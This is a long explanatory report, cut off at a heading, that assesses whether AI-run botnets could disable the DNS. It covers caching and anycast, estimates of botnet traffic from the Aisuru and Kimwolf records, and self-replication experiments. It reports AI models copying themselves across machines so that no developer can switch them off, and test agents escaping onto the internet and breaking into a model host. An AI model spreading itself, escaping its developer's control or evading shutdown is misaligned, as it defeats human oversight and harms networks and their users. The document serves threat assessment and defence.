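# AI-run botnets and denial-of-service attacks on the DNS: judging the threat and withstanding it

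## How the DNS, botnets and denial-of-service attacks work

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. It translates the names people type, such as www.example.org, into the numerical addresses machines use to reach each other. Nearly every web page, email and app depends on this translation. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines under common control. Its operator can launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack by ordering all of them to send traffic to one target at the same time. The target runs out of some resource and stops serving its real users. When the target is a DNS server, services can become unreachable even though their own machines are working.

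In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year or sooner, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Whether an AI directing millions of machines could disable the DNS depends at least as much on how the DNS and botnets already work as on the AI.

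### One lookup, step by step

Suppose someone opens www.example.org on a phone. The phone holds only a small program, a stub resolver, which cannot do the whole search. It passes the question to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names on behalf of many users. An internet provider usually runs it, or an employer, or a company that offers the service to the public. If the resolver already has a fresh copy of the answer, it replies at once and the lookup is over. If it has nothing stored, it works through the name from the right-hand end:

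1. The resolver queries a root server, at the top of the DNS. The root server does not hold the address of www.example.org. It returns a referral, which is a list of the servers responsible for .org.
2. The resolver queries one of the .org servers. These serve a top-level domain (TLD), the last part of a name, and they return another referral, this time to the servers for example.org.
3. The resolver queries an authoritative server for example.org, one that holds the official records for that domain, and receives the numerical address.
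4. The resolver passes the address to the phone and keeps copies of what it has learned on the way.

A resolver must know where the root servers are before it can use them to find anything else, so resolver software comes with a short list of their names and addresses, called the root hints file. IANA, which keeps the internet's central registries, describes this file in *Root Name Servers*, alongside the official list of root server operators.

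Hoffman and Fujiwara (2024) concede in *DNS Terminology*, the internet engineers' own glossary, that "the DNS" has no single consistent definition. The damage from an attack meant to "disable the DNS" therefore depends on which servers fail. If a recursive resolver fails, its users can't look up nearly any names, but nobody else is affected. A domain disappears for everybody if its authoritative servers fail. Many companies rent those servers from a managed DNS provider, so an attack on one provider can disable a great many names, as the 2016 attack on Dyn did. A TLD is an even larger target. DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) counted 166.6 million names under .com alone at the end of June 2026, and 316 country-code TLDs such as .de and .uk.

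### Stored answers and how long they last

Resolvers rarely go through every step, because they keep recent answers. If someone using the same resolver has recently opened a .org site, the resolver still has the list of .org servers and starts at step 2. If someone has just opened www.example.org, the resolver already has its address. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of queries require a new contact with the root.

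Every DNS record carries a time to live (TTL), the maximum number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it before consulting the source again. The domain holder chooses the value, which can be anything from zero to 2,147,483,647 seconds, or about 68 years. As Hoffman and Fujiwara note, a resolver's operator may discard records sooner, and some resolvers ignore very short TTLs against the standard's advice. Resolvers also store negative answers, so repeated queries for the same mistyped name need not each cause a new search.

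The TTL determines how long caching protects users from a failure further up the DNS hierarchy. If a resolver's stored records are evenly spread in age between zero and the TTL, T, and their source stops answering, roughly t/T of them will have expired after a time t, and all of them by t = T. Answers from the root last up to two days, so a ten-minute outage of the entire root would expire about 10/2,880 of them, or a third of one percent. If a website's records had a TTL of five minutes, an outage of its servers would empty every cache of them within five minutes. Real caches are less regular than this, but the difference is so large that the approximation hardly matters. The estimate also fits what happened in December 2025, when most of the root was attacked for just under ten minutes. Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that the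 operators knew of nothing worse than minor delays for some lookups that missed the cache.

A short TTL lets a company move visitors quickly from a broken server to a working one, because old answers expire sooner. But its visitors then need a new answer from its DNS servers every few minutes.

### Thirteen root identities at two thousand sites

The 13 root servers that the internet is often said to depend on are identities, named A to M, and each is a service run on many machines. Twelve organisations run them, since the American company Verisign operates both A and J. The others include two universities, NASA, the US Army's research laboratory, the Swedish operator Netnod and Japan's WIDE Project. The number 13 comes from an early size limit on DNS replies, which could comfortably fit only 13 names, according to Make Tech Easier. The same article, citing the operators' live count, gives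 2,003 working instances worldwide on 11 August 2026.

Anycast lets many sites share one IP address. Each site announces the address to the internet's routers, and each router forwards traffic towards whichever site its routing tables rank as closest, so the user doesn't choose the site. Queries to the K root from Nairobi and Reykjavík carry the same destination address but may well reach sites on different continents. A site's catchment is the part of the internet whose traffic arrives there. Some root sites are global and accept traffic from anywhere, while local ones announce themselves only to neighbouring networks, sometimes to a single internet provider.

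Anycast also divides attack traffic. If routing sends packets from a hijacked camera in Brazil to the K root site in São Paulo, the camera cannot flood the site in Amsterdam. Traffic from a botnet spread around the world is therefore split among many sites, though usually unevenly. A small site whose catchment contains many infected homes can be overloaded while the others are nearly idle. If this happens to a root server site, resolvers in its catchment can still try the twelve other root identities, whereas an ordinary company with two authoritative servers in one building has no comparable fallback.

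The root sites also use a mix of software and networks, so a flaw in any one product should leave much of the system working. Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists four name server programs in use and hundreds of network providers.

The DNS root normally receives about 1.6 million queries per second, an average of about 800 at each of its some 2,000 sites. On 29 June 2026, a resolver software update by one group of networks accidentally doubled the load to 3.2 million, where it stayed for about a week. The extra queries had no measurable effect on availability or performance, according to Root Server Operators' *June 2026 Traffic Increase* (2026), and the operators took no measures against them. The root can therefore carry at least twice its usual load of well-formed queries, though we can't tell from this episode how much more it could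 carry.

### What a botnet is made of

Botnets are nearly as old as the public internet. Criminals use them to send spam, spread malicious software and flood companies with bogus traffic. They used to consist mostly of personal computers, but today the typical member is a badly secured household device, such as a router, security camera, television box or kitchen appliance. Kimwolf, a recent botnet that had more than two million devices at its peak, consisted mostly of off-brand Android TV boxes, according to *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by ETV Bharat.

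One reason is that a laptop gets regular updates and has an owner who notices when it slows down, while a cheap TV box runs day and night, may never get an update from its maker, and still plays films when infected, so its owners see nothing wrong. Manufacturers also sell these boxes in huge identical batches, so one flaw lets attackers into all of them. The security of things like thermostats and home cameras "has historically been very weak", Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP. The weak processor matters little, because sending junk traffic takes little computation and the attacker mainly gains the household's internet connection.

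In the classic botnet design, each infected device connects to a command server and waits for orders. The operator sends an order once, naming a target and a duration, and the server relays it to every device. Home routers generally let this traffic through because the connection starts from inside the home. Police or network companies can cut the operator off from the whole botnet by seizing the command server or, in the many botnets that use the DNS to find it, its domain name. Some operators therefore use peer-to-peer botnets, which are harder to shut down because the infected devices pass orders among themselves.

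### What a flood uses up

DDoS attacks differ in the resource they exhaust, and the remedy differs with it.

| What runs out | Measured in | Effect on the target | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link bandwidth | Bits per second | The connection fills up and genuine traffic cannot get in | Bigger links, more sites, filtering before the traffic reaches the link |
| Packet handling | Packets per second | Routers and firewalls drop traffic although the link has room | Equipment that discards junk early and cheaply |
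| Computing or query capacity | Requests or queries per second | Servers cannot work out all the answers | More servers, limits on how much each sender may ask |

An assessor who knows only an attack's bandwidth cannot tell how hard it was to handle, because the same bandwidth in smaller packets means more work for a router that must examine each one. *DDoS Attack Has Varying Impacts on DNS Root Servers* (Xu, 2016) describes a June 2016 attack that sent about 10 million packets per second, or 17 gigabits per second (Gbps), to each of the 13 root identities. The packets therefore averaged about 210 bytes. In full-sized packets of 1,500 bytes, the same 17 Gbps would have been only 1.4 million packets per second, a seventh as many for a router to examine.

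In its DDoS threat report for the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a single server or website, that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and that an attack above one terabit per second (Tbps, or 1,000 Gbps) strains even major internet infrastructure. The company counted 935 attacks above 1 Tbps in those six months, 805 of them in the second quarter. But almost 97% of attacks aimed at the network layer stayed under 500 megabits per second, and nine in ten ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks and sees only what reaches its own network, so its counts are a better guide to trends than to the internet as a whole.

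Attack traffic can reach the target directly or by reflection. In a direct-path attack, the hijacked machines send traffic straight to the target, so its volume is limited to their combined upload capacity. In a reflection attack, they send small requests to third-party servers and forge the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers reply to the victim. If the replies are larger than the requests, the attack is also amplified. A botnet that uploads B bits per second and draws replies k times the size of its requests delivers about k × B bits per second to the victim, and for some services k runs from the tens into the hundreds. Reflection works only where a network lets traffic with forged sender addresses leave. Source address validation, which checks that outgoing traffic carries a genuine sender address, stops it at the origin.

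The DNS can be either the target of a denial-of-service attack or the tool used to carry it out, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a DNS flood, attackers send the target's own authoritative servers more queries than they can answer. In DNS amplification, attackers use open resolvers to send large replies to a victim that may have nothing to do with the DNS. Open resolvers accept queries from almost anyone, usually because they are misconfigured.

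Even Cloudflare's report confuses direct floods with reflected attacks. Its summary describes a shift from botnet floods to reflection and amplification, and cites as evidence the rise in DNS floods from 25.7% to 40.0% of network-layer attacks between the first and second quarters. But the report defines a DNS flood as query traffic sent directly by a botnet. The claim is better supported by the report's finding that attacks reflected off exposed corporate directory servers rose nearly sevenfold. For the safety of the DNS itself, the growth in DNS floods matters more, and address validation will do little to stop them when the senders use their real addresses.

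Caching lets users do without the authoritative server for a while, but it does not protect the server, because hijacked machines can send it queries even when the answer is cached.

### Three things people call an "AI botnet"

The phrase covers three quite different machines, and evidence for one of them is regularly quoted as evidence for another.

The least exotic kind is a conventional botnet steered with AI. The infected TV boxes run ordinary malicious software, and an AI system elsewhere does work that human operators used to do, such as finding new flaws, choosing targets or adjusting an attack as the defence responds. Espionage offers a precedent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code agent to break into technology firms and government agencies, with people doing as little as 10 to 20% of the work. Homeland Security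 Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) collects analysts' reactions to the report. The campaign involved no botnet, and the percentages are Anthropic's own. Still, Chandrasekaran considers this kind of AI use the biggest threat at present, ahead of AI systems going rogue.

A botnet can also consist of hijacked AI agents. An agent is a program, such as a coding assistant, in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a user's computer. Because agents fetch material from the internet and act on it, an attacker who plants malicious content in the right public place may get control of people's machines without singling them out. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how an attacker could gather such machines into a botnet and use it for DDoS attacks and other purposes. A botnet can also be made of hijacked AI servers. It would have fewer machines than a camera botnet,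 but they would have fast processors and often fast connections. In these botnets, the attacker gets in through the AI but may not use the model after taking over the machine.

The third thing is a replicating model, an AI model that installs working copies of itself on other machines and runs on the machines it captures. It is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, but it can also work out how to attack unfamiliar devices. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that ran openly available language models on the machines it had taken over and devised a separate attack for each new target. It spread across a test network of Linux, Windows and household-type devices through common corporate security holes. Since the worm needs no commercial AI service, no AI company can switch it off by closing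 an account.

Amodei's warning concerns this kind. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, set out Anthropic's evidence a month later. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. They expect a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

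Outside experts are divided on how significant this is. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but its likelihood was unknown. Chandrasekaran found the results unsurprising and pointed out that nobody had independently verified them. For now, the replicating botnet is a hypothesis with some laboratory support, and neither experiment tested a DDoS attack.

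An AI-run botnet is one in which an AI system recruits the machines, steers the attacks, or does both. The AI doesn't change the upload speed of a hijacked TV box, so a threat assessment has to look at whether the AI gathers more boxes, holds on to them longer or aims them better.

### The questions to answer, in order

A claim that AI could take down the DNS is really a chain of claims, and each link presupposes the one before. If G stands for gathering enough machines, O for overwhelming some part of the DNS with them, S for the failure spreading to services people depend on, and U for defenders being unable to contain it, then

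P(disaster) = P(G) × P(O given G) × P(S given G and O) × P(U given G, O and S).

If each of the four links is given an even chance, the combined probability is about 6%. The real probabilities are contested, but the formula guards against the common mistake of presenting impressive evidence for the first link and taking the other three for granted. The links are also matters of degree. An answer is worth little unless it specifies a target, a size and a duration, because losing the root for ten minutes is very different from losing a large managed DNS provider for three days.

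To build and keep a botnet, an attacker must find vulnerable devices, infect them faster than it loses them to their owners and rival attackers, and keep control when someone attacks the command system.

A botnet can overwhelm a particular set of DNS servers only if the traffic it can actually deliver, after anycast has divided it up, exceeds their bandwidth, packet-handling capacity or query capacity.

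Whether the failure spreads depends on the TTLs, on how many services share the failed servers, and on what hospitals, banks and other users can still do without them.

Defenders can limit an attack at every earlier link in the chain, from securing TV boxes to keeping spare DNS servers. They have little time to respond once it has begun. Cloudflare has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds and ended before an analyst could have read the alert.

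## Estimating how much traffic a botnet can send

The largest DDoS attack that any company had disclosed by early 2026 peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds. The botnet behind it had somewhere between one and four million machines, so each one delivered roughly 8 to 31 megabits per second (Mbps), which many ordinary home connections can upload. An assessor can do the same sum forwards to estimate what another botnet could send:

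T = N × s × u × (1 − L)

The traffic that arrives at the target is T = N × s × u × (1 − L), where N is the number of hijacked machines, s is the share of them online and taking part, u is the upload rate each can use, and L is the fraction of traffic lost on the way. Two million machines, half of them taking part at 20 Mbps each, with a tenth of the traffic lost, would deliver 18 Tbps. Because the factors multiply, an assessor who estimates three of them at twice their true value gets eight times the true figure.

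The formula has no term for amplification because the botnets behind the recent records hardly used any. SecurityWeek reported that most attacks by Aisuru, the botnet that set those records, went straight to the target with genuine sender addresses, partly because the malware lacked the system privileges needed to forge them. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025) reports that Microsoft likewise found almost no forged addresses in a 15.7 Tbps attack on its cloud.

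### Aisuru and Kimwolf

XLab, the research lab of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, first described the Aisuru botnet in August 2024. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025) reports that Aisuru had taken part in attacks on the platform that distributed the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), it includes home routers, video recorders, internet-connected cameras, firewalls and virtual machines in public clouds.

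The first signs of Kimwolf, a botnet of off-brand Android TV boxes, appeared in October 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that XLab had found "definitive evidence" that the same criminals and infrastructure had spread both Kimwolf and another botnet, Aisuru. Cloudflare often treats the two as a single botnet, Aisuru-Kimwolf.

Kimwolf got into homes largely through residential proxies, which are household connections rented out to carry other people's traffic, often without the owner's knowledge. A home router normally refuses connections from outside, which shields even a badly secured TV box behind it. But proxy software runs inside the home and relays strangers' traffic, so an attacker can use it to get past the router. More than a thousand models of TV box came with such software from the factory, and Kimwolf's operators targeted it specifically.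 Some boxes were infected without this route. Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet* reports that researchers who bought several popular models found the malicious code already running on them when new. A survey of devices exposed to the open internet would therefore miss many of those that Kimwolf could reach.

Aisuru's attacks grew about fivefold in half a year, from 6.35 Tbps in May 2025 to 29.7 Tbps in October according to Cloudflare, and the 31.4 Tbps attack followed. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) counts 19 world records in 2025, nine of them in September. Part of the growth came from more machines, and Microsoft also pointed to faster home fibre and more powerful household devices, which let each machine send more.

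The 31.4 Tbps attack took place in November 2025, according to Cloudflare's annual report. The telecoms magazine Pipeline, summarising a report by the network operator Arelion, puts it in December instead. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* places it "just weeks" before a separate campaign that began on 19 December and peaked at 24 Tbps, which is consistent with November but would also allow a date in early December.

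The annual report also identifies the record as a flood of UDP packets, which a machine can send without first setting up a connection. The Hacker News (2026) listed it among HTTP attacks, which overload servers with web requests. The formula estimates bandwidth, so it would be of little use for an attack made of web requests.

Sources disagree about when the second-largest attack, at 29.7 Tbps, took place. Cloudflare's Aisuru briefing gives both 31 October and around 6 October, while *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) includes it in the quarter that ended in September. The estimate doesn't depend on the date, but the discrepancy makes it unwise to read much into small changes between quarterly figures.

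### What each machine sent

The estimate from the record depends on which machine count is used. Cloudflare estimates one to four million hosts, a very wide range, while its Aisuru briefing gives only about 500,000, a number that had doubled in four weeks. For Kimwolf alone, Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* reports an estimated capacity of nearly 30 Tbps and a daily peak of about 1.83 million infected addresses.

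| Traffic | Assumed machines | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 29.7 Tbps, Aisuru attack | 500,000 | 59 Mbps |
| 31.4 Tbps, record attack | 1 million | 31 Mbps |
| 30 Tbps, Kimwolf's estimated capacity | 1.83 million | 16 Mbps |
| 31.4 Tbps, record attack | 4 million | 8 Mbps |

These averages assume that every machine took part, which is almost certainly false. Some were switched off, and operators used others for different work. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in October that Aisuru's operators were renting hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services. If the botnet had two million machines, half of them joined the record attack, and a fifth of their traffic was lost, then each participating machine sent about 39 Mbps.

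Kimwolf's operators rent out their victims' bandwidth for as little as $0.20 per gigabyte. At that price, 35 seconds of traffic at 31.4 Tbps is worth at most about $27,000, and three days of it would be worth about $200 million. The operator would actually lose far less, because no proxy customer would buy that much traffic, but an operator motivated by money still has some reason to keep attacks short. Cloudflare suggests another reason, which is to do as much damage as possible before anyone detects the attack. Aisuru's attacks typically hold their peak for 30 to 70 seconds.

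Machines also differ widely from the average. A single cloud server that uploads at one gigabit per second contributes as much as 100 TV boxes at 10 Mbps each. If a few thousand fast machines supplied much of the record traffic, adding another million TV boxes would raise the total by less than the average suggests.

Advertised connection speeds are a poor guide to u. Cloudflare compares a 12 Tbps flood to the bandwidth of 56,075 typical American home connections, or 214 Mbps per home, which looks like a download speed. A flood uses upload bandwidth, which on many home connections is several times lower, and the TV box or its Wi-Fi link may be slower still. Using 214 Mbps in the formula would give an estimate of 214 Tbps for a million-machine botnet, almost seven times the record.

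Cloudflare received the 31.4 Tbps after any losses, so the machines must have sent at least that much. Some of a large botnet's traffic never leaves the networks of the infected homes' internet providers. NETSCOUT, a company that sells network monitoring and DDoS protection, found that outbound attacks above 1.5 Tbps from customers' homes had seriously disrupted several broadband operators. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) describes attacks of billions of packets per second that overwhelmed line cards, the router components that forward traffic, and cut off customers who weren't targets. When L is high, less traffic reaches the target, but the attack can still disrupt the infected homes' providers and their other customers.

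### Addresses are not devices

Reports get the number of machines wrong more often than any other factor, although it looks like the easiest to measure. Defenders see internet addresses, and counting them can overstate the number of machines. Many home providers periodically give customers a new address, so one TV box can appear under several in a week. An attacker who sends traffic through residential proxies can also switch from one household's address to another. Counting addresses can also understate the number, since several infected devices in one home usually share an address, and some providers put many homes behind one.

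The best measurement of Kimwolf comes from XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*. XLab took control of one of the domain names that infected devices contacted for orders and counted the addresses that contacted it. It saw about 1.36 million on 3 December 2025, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December, and 2.7 million distinct addresses over the three days. Because devices change addresses, a longer count makes the botnet look bigger even if no new device joins it. The security firm Synthient counted about 12 million addresses per week, according to Hackread. If about two million devices were infected, that would be six addresses per device. Kimwolf was also growing at the time, so address changes may not explain the whole difference.

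XLab's daily figures are the ones to use in the formula because they count devices requesting commands over a period short enough to limit double counting. They give roughly 1.5 million machines online on a given day (N × s). That number can drop quickly. Kimwolf's daily active machines fell to about 200,000 after it lost other command servers, according to Security Affairs.

The largest botnet size in circulation is 13.5 million, from the DDoS protection company Qrator Labs. The company has followed this botnet since March 2025, when it blocked 1.33 million addresses in a single attack. The summary of Qrator Labs' *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) describes growth to 13.5 million "infected devices", but the report later gives the same figure as the number of IP addresses the company blocked during a wave of attacks. Qrator Labs (2025) had already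 used the two terms interchangeably in an announcement about an attack from 5.76 million addresses. That attack came in two waves about an hour apart, with some three million addresses in each. We can't tell from the address count whether the waves came from two sets of devices or largely from one set that switched to new proxy addresses in between.

TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) repeated the 13.5 million figure as a count of infected devices. It also connected the botnet to Qrator's largest attack of the quarter, which peaked at 2.07 Tbps, although Qrator did not make that connection. If 13.5 million devices had each sent even 8 Mbps, they would have produced over 100 Tbps. The device count and the attack's peak don't contradict each other, because Qrator observed this botnet sending web requests rather than trying to fill network links. But 13.5 million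 is not a suitable value for N in the formula.

A quarter later, the largest botnet in Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) was down to 2.09 million "devices". In July 2026 the protection company StormWall announced a botnet of 9.4 million IP addresses, up from 3.1 million for the largest a year earlier. CNews' *Эксперты StormWall выявили ключевые тренды в области DDoS-атак в России* (2026) presents this as growth in the number of devices. StormWall was describing attacks on Russian targets, and nothing shows that its botnet was the one Qrator had been following. Read as a single series, the figures would suggest that 11 million devices vanished in spring and seven million came back in summer, which is hard to believe.

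The security firm Infoblox found that nearly 25% of its customers had looked up a domain name related to Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity quotes the firm as explaining that these customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf's operators targeted. The lookups do not show that Kimwolf had infected a quarter of Infoblox's customers.

### How often the giant attacks come

Cloudflare has published the longest public series on very large attacks, but it changed what it was counting at the turn of the year.

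| Quarter | Attacks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 717 | 1 Tbps, or 1 billion packets per second, or 1 million requests per second |
| Q2 2025 | about 850 | same |
| Q3 2025 | 1,304 | same |
| Q4 2025 | 1,824 | same |
| Q1 2026 | 130 | 1 Tbps only |
| Q2 2026 | 805 | same |
| Q3 2026 | 251 | same |

The second-quarter figure for 2025 is calculated from the 54% rise that Cloudflare reported for the third quarter, and the 130 is the half-year total of 935 minus the second quarter's 805. Most of the column's apparent 93% drop in giant attacks over the winter may be due to how they are defined. In the campaign that began on 19 December 2025, for instance, Cloudflare counted 902 attacks above its thresholds, but only 329 of them exceeded the bandwidth threshold.

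The definition stays the same within 2026, so the sixfold rise and the 69% fall are real changes in what Cloudflare saw. Cloudflare's third-quarter report (2026) suggests that police action against four large botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf among them, may explain the fall. But the timing fits poorly, because the police acted in March and the worst quarter came straight afterwards. Similarly, the largest botnet in Qrator's data shrank in the second quarter, which Qrator credits to the police, yet the number of attacks above 1 Tbps on its customers rose from 4 to 12. The smaller successors may have needed some months to use up the remaining devices, or the attackers may have had other reasons, and seven quarters of data under two definitions are not enough to tell.

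Attacks above 1 Tbps are rare. They made up about one in 72,500 of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026. Of the total, 98% stayed under 1 Gbps and 96% ended within ten minutes.

For the DNS, the rate a botnet can sustain matters as much as its peak, since even a five-minute TTL outlasts a 35-second flood. There is little evidence about sustained rates. Qrator's 2.07 Tbps attack had an intense phase of 40 minutes, but it consisted of 11 spikes, only four of which passed 1 Tbps. In August 2026 Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic from botnets descended from Mirai, a family that includes Aisuru. That averages about 170 Gbps over the month, or half a percent of the record attack's peak. One of those attacks lasted nearly 50 hours. The average measures only what operators chose to send to Cloudflare's customers, and they could surely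 have sent more. Still, no one has publicly shown a botnet sustaining tens of terabits per second for even an hour.

Like Cloudflare, the other companies sell protection and mainly see attacks on their own customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Cloudflare saw 130 attacks above 1 Tbps and Qrator saw four. In the third quarter, Cloudflare's count fell by two thirds, while StormWall reported that attacks above 2 Tbps had become monthly events in Russia. These reports may all be accurate, but they differ so much that a percentage without a base, such as the 1,286% annual rise in very large attacks in NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand* (2026), is of little use to an assessor.

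NETSCOUT and Cloudflare also seem to disagree about how the traffic reaches its target, but most of the conflict disappears once Cloudflare's DNS floods are counted as direct attacks. NETSCOUT found that direct-path attacks made up 64.4% of the 9.1 million it recorded in the first half of 2026, and that their share had grown for a third half-year in a row, while Cloudflare described a shift towards reflection. Attacks reflected off corporate directory servers surged but then fell by 99.5% in the third quarter. Reflection off open DNS resolvers tripled, but only to 3.4% of attacks. These shares ignore the size of attacks, so a 200 Mbps attack counts as much as a 20 Tbps one. For the largest botnets, the direct-path formula is still the better way to estimate traffic.

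### Setting the traffic against a defender's capacity

Cloudflare states that its network has 500 Tbps of capacity. The record attack was 6.3% of that. At 8 to 31 Mbps per machine, a botnet would need between 16 and 64 million machines to fill the network. Qrator's 13.5 million addresses would not be enough, even if each were a device sending 31 Mbps.

The comparison somewhat overstates the defender's advantage. Customers' ordinary traffic uses part of the 500 Tbps. The capacity is also spread over more than 330 cities, an average of about 1.5 Tbps in each, and anycast splits attack traffic unevenly among them. In the second quarter of 2026, 21% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked came from Brazil. If a fifth of a 31.4 Tbps flood came from a single country, the sites serving that country would receive 6.3 Tbps, which is more than the combined capacity of four average sites.

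Few organisations have anything like this capacity. A botnet could fill 1 Tbps with about 32,000 to 127,000 machines sending at the rates seen in the record attack, a small fraction of Kimwolf's total. The attacker would not have to build the botnet. According to Yoachimik and Pacheco, distributors rented out "chunks" of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

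## Judging whether AI can recruit and hold millions of machines

Criminals have already recruited millions of machines without AI. The four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities moved against in March 2026 had together infected more than three million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). An AI that only matched this would add little to the threat. It would add a great deal if it recruited tens of millions of machines, or if it kept control of its machines after losing its command servers. The Kimwolf botnet lost most of its active devices when it lost its command servers.

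### Amodei's warning and the objections to it

Amodei published his warning on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he worried that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of the takeover within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

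ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that he pointed to an incident in July, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could in principle switch them off. A persistent botnet would need computers that the AI's developer doesn't control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the same reporters that an agent might get them by contacting a cloud provider and moving to its computers.

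Many security researchers doubted the botnet was feasible, as *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported within days. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University argued that an attacker has no single system to compromise, because internet traffic passes through millions of routers from different makers with different operating systems. This is a good argument against a takeover of the entire internet, but Moshe Vardi of Rice University pointed out in the same article that an attack doesn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster. Misra's argument is much weaker against a flood aimed at DNS servers, because a flood needs only a large number of devices that share a flaw. Kimwolf's operators found about two million of them among cheap TV boxes.

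Other critics thought the AI would run out of computing power. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that a large-scale takeover would take an enormous number of advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export controls, and that AI agents would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas said that the same shortage holds criminals back. Sceptics also argued that models were too big to move efficiently, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. These objections apply to a replicating model, which has to run on the machines it captures, but hardly to a conventional botnet steered with AI, since one AI system on a rented server could direct any number of infected cameras.

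### A language model on fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's post of 12 October, by Zhou and Freeman, was largely a reply to the objections about size and computing power. To test whether household devices could run a capable model, Anthropic's researchers bought and connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in all. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how they then split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with about 25 billion parameters, into parts that the boxes ran together. The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the post at length. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

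At that speed the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens of planning, trial and error to get into one unfamiliar device, a single infection would take about three days. The experiment refutes the claim that a model of this size needs advanced chips to run, but it supports Thickstun's broader point, because a model this slow can't do much.

Moving the model is easier than running it. Models are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter, so 25 billion parameters would take up 12.5 gigabytes. A home connection uploading at 20 Mbps could send that in about 83 minutes.

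Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware takes a separate skill, which Anthropic tested separately. The small model Qwen3.5-9B managed to set up eight of the nine types of hardware in that test. The nine included Macs, Jetson Nanos (small computers popular in robotics) and RTX 4090 graphics cards. Makers and users have published plenty of documentation for all three, so the unnamed chip in an off-brand oven would probably be harder to set up.

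The end-to-end test required a model to find a machine on a network, break in, deliver a payload, run it, and repeat the process from that machine. GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. No other open model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence. Anthropic had made the break-in trivial by leaving the machines unlocked, and it calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

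GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a TV box. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic hosted it on a server of its own, from which it set up a small Llama model on every machine it reached. The models it left behind were therefore much weaker than GLM-5.2, and switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread. Anthropic's warning that a replicator would have no central point to shut off applies to a future small model that can do what GLM-5.2 did. So far, one model has run on TV boxes, another has set itself up on strange hardware and a third has completed the whole sequence, but no model has done all three.

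Anthropic also describes replicators that would avoid slow household hardware. One could break into data centres. Another could steal people's accounts with commercial AI providers, or cover its expenses by selling work on freelancing sites. These are scenarios, and The Korea Times notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. A replicator that depended on commercial accounts would lose the main advantage of the TV boxes, since the provider could close the accounts.

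### Tests that included the break-in

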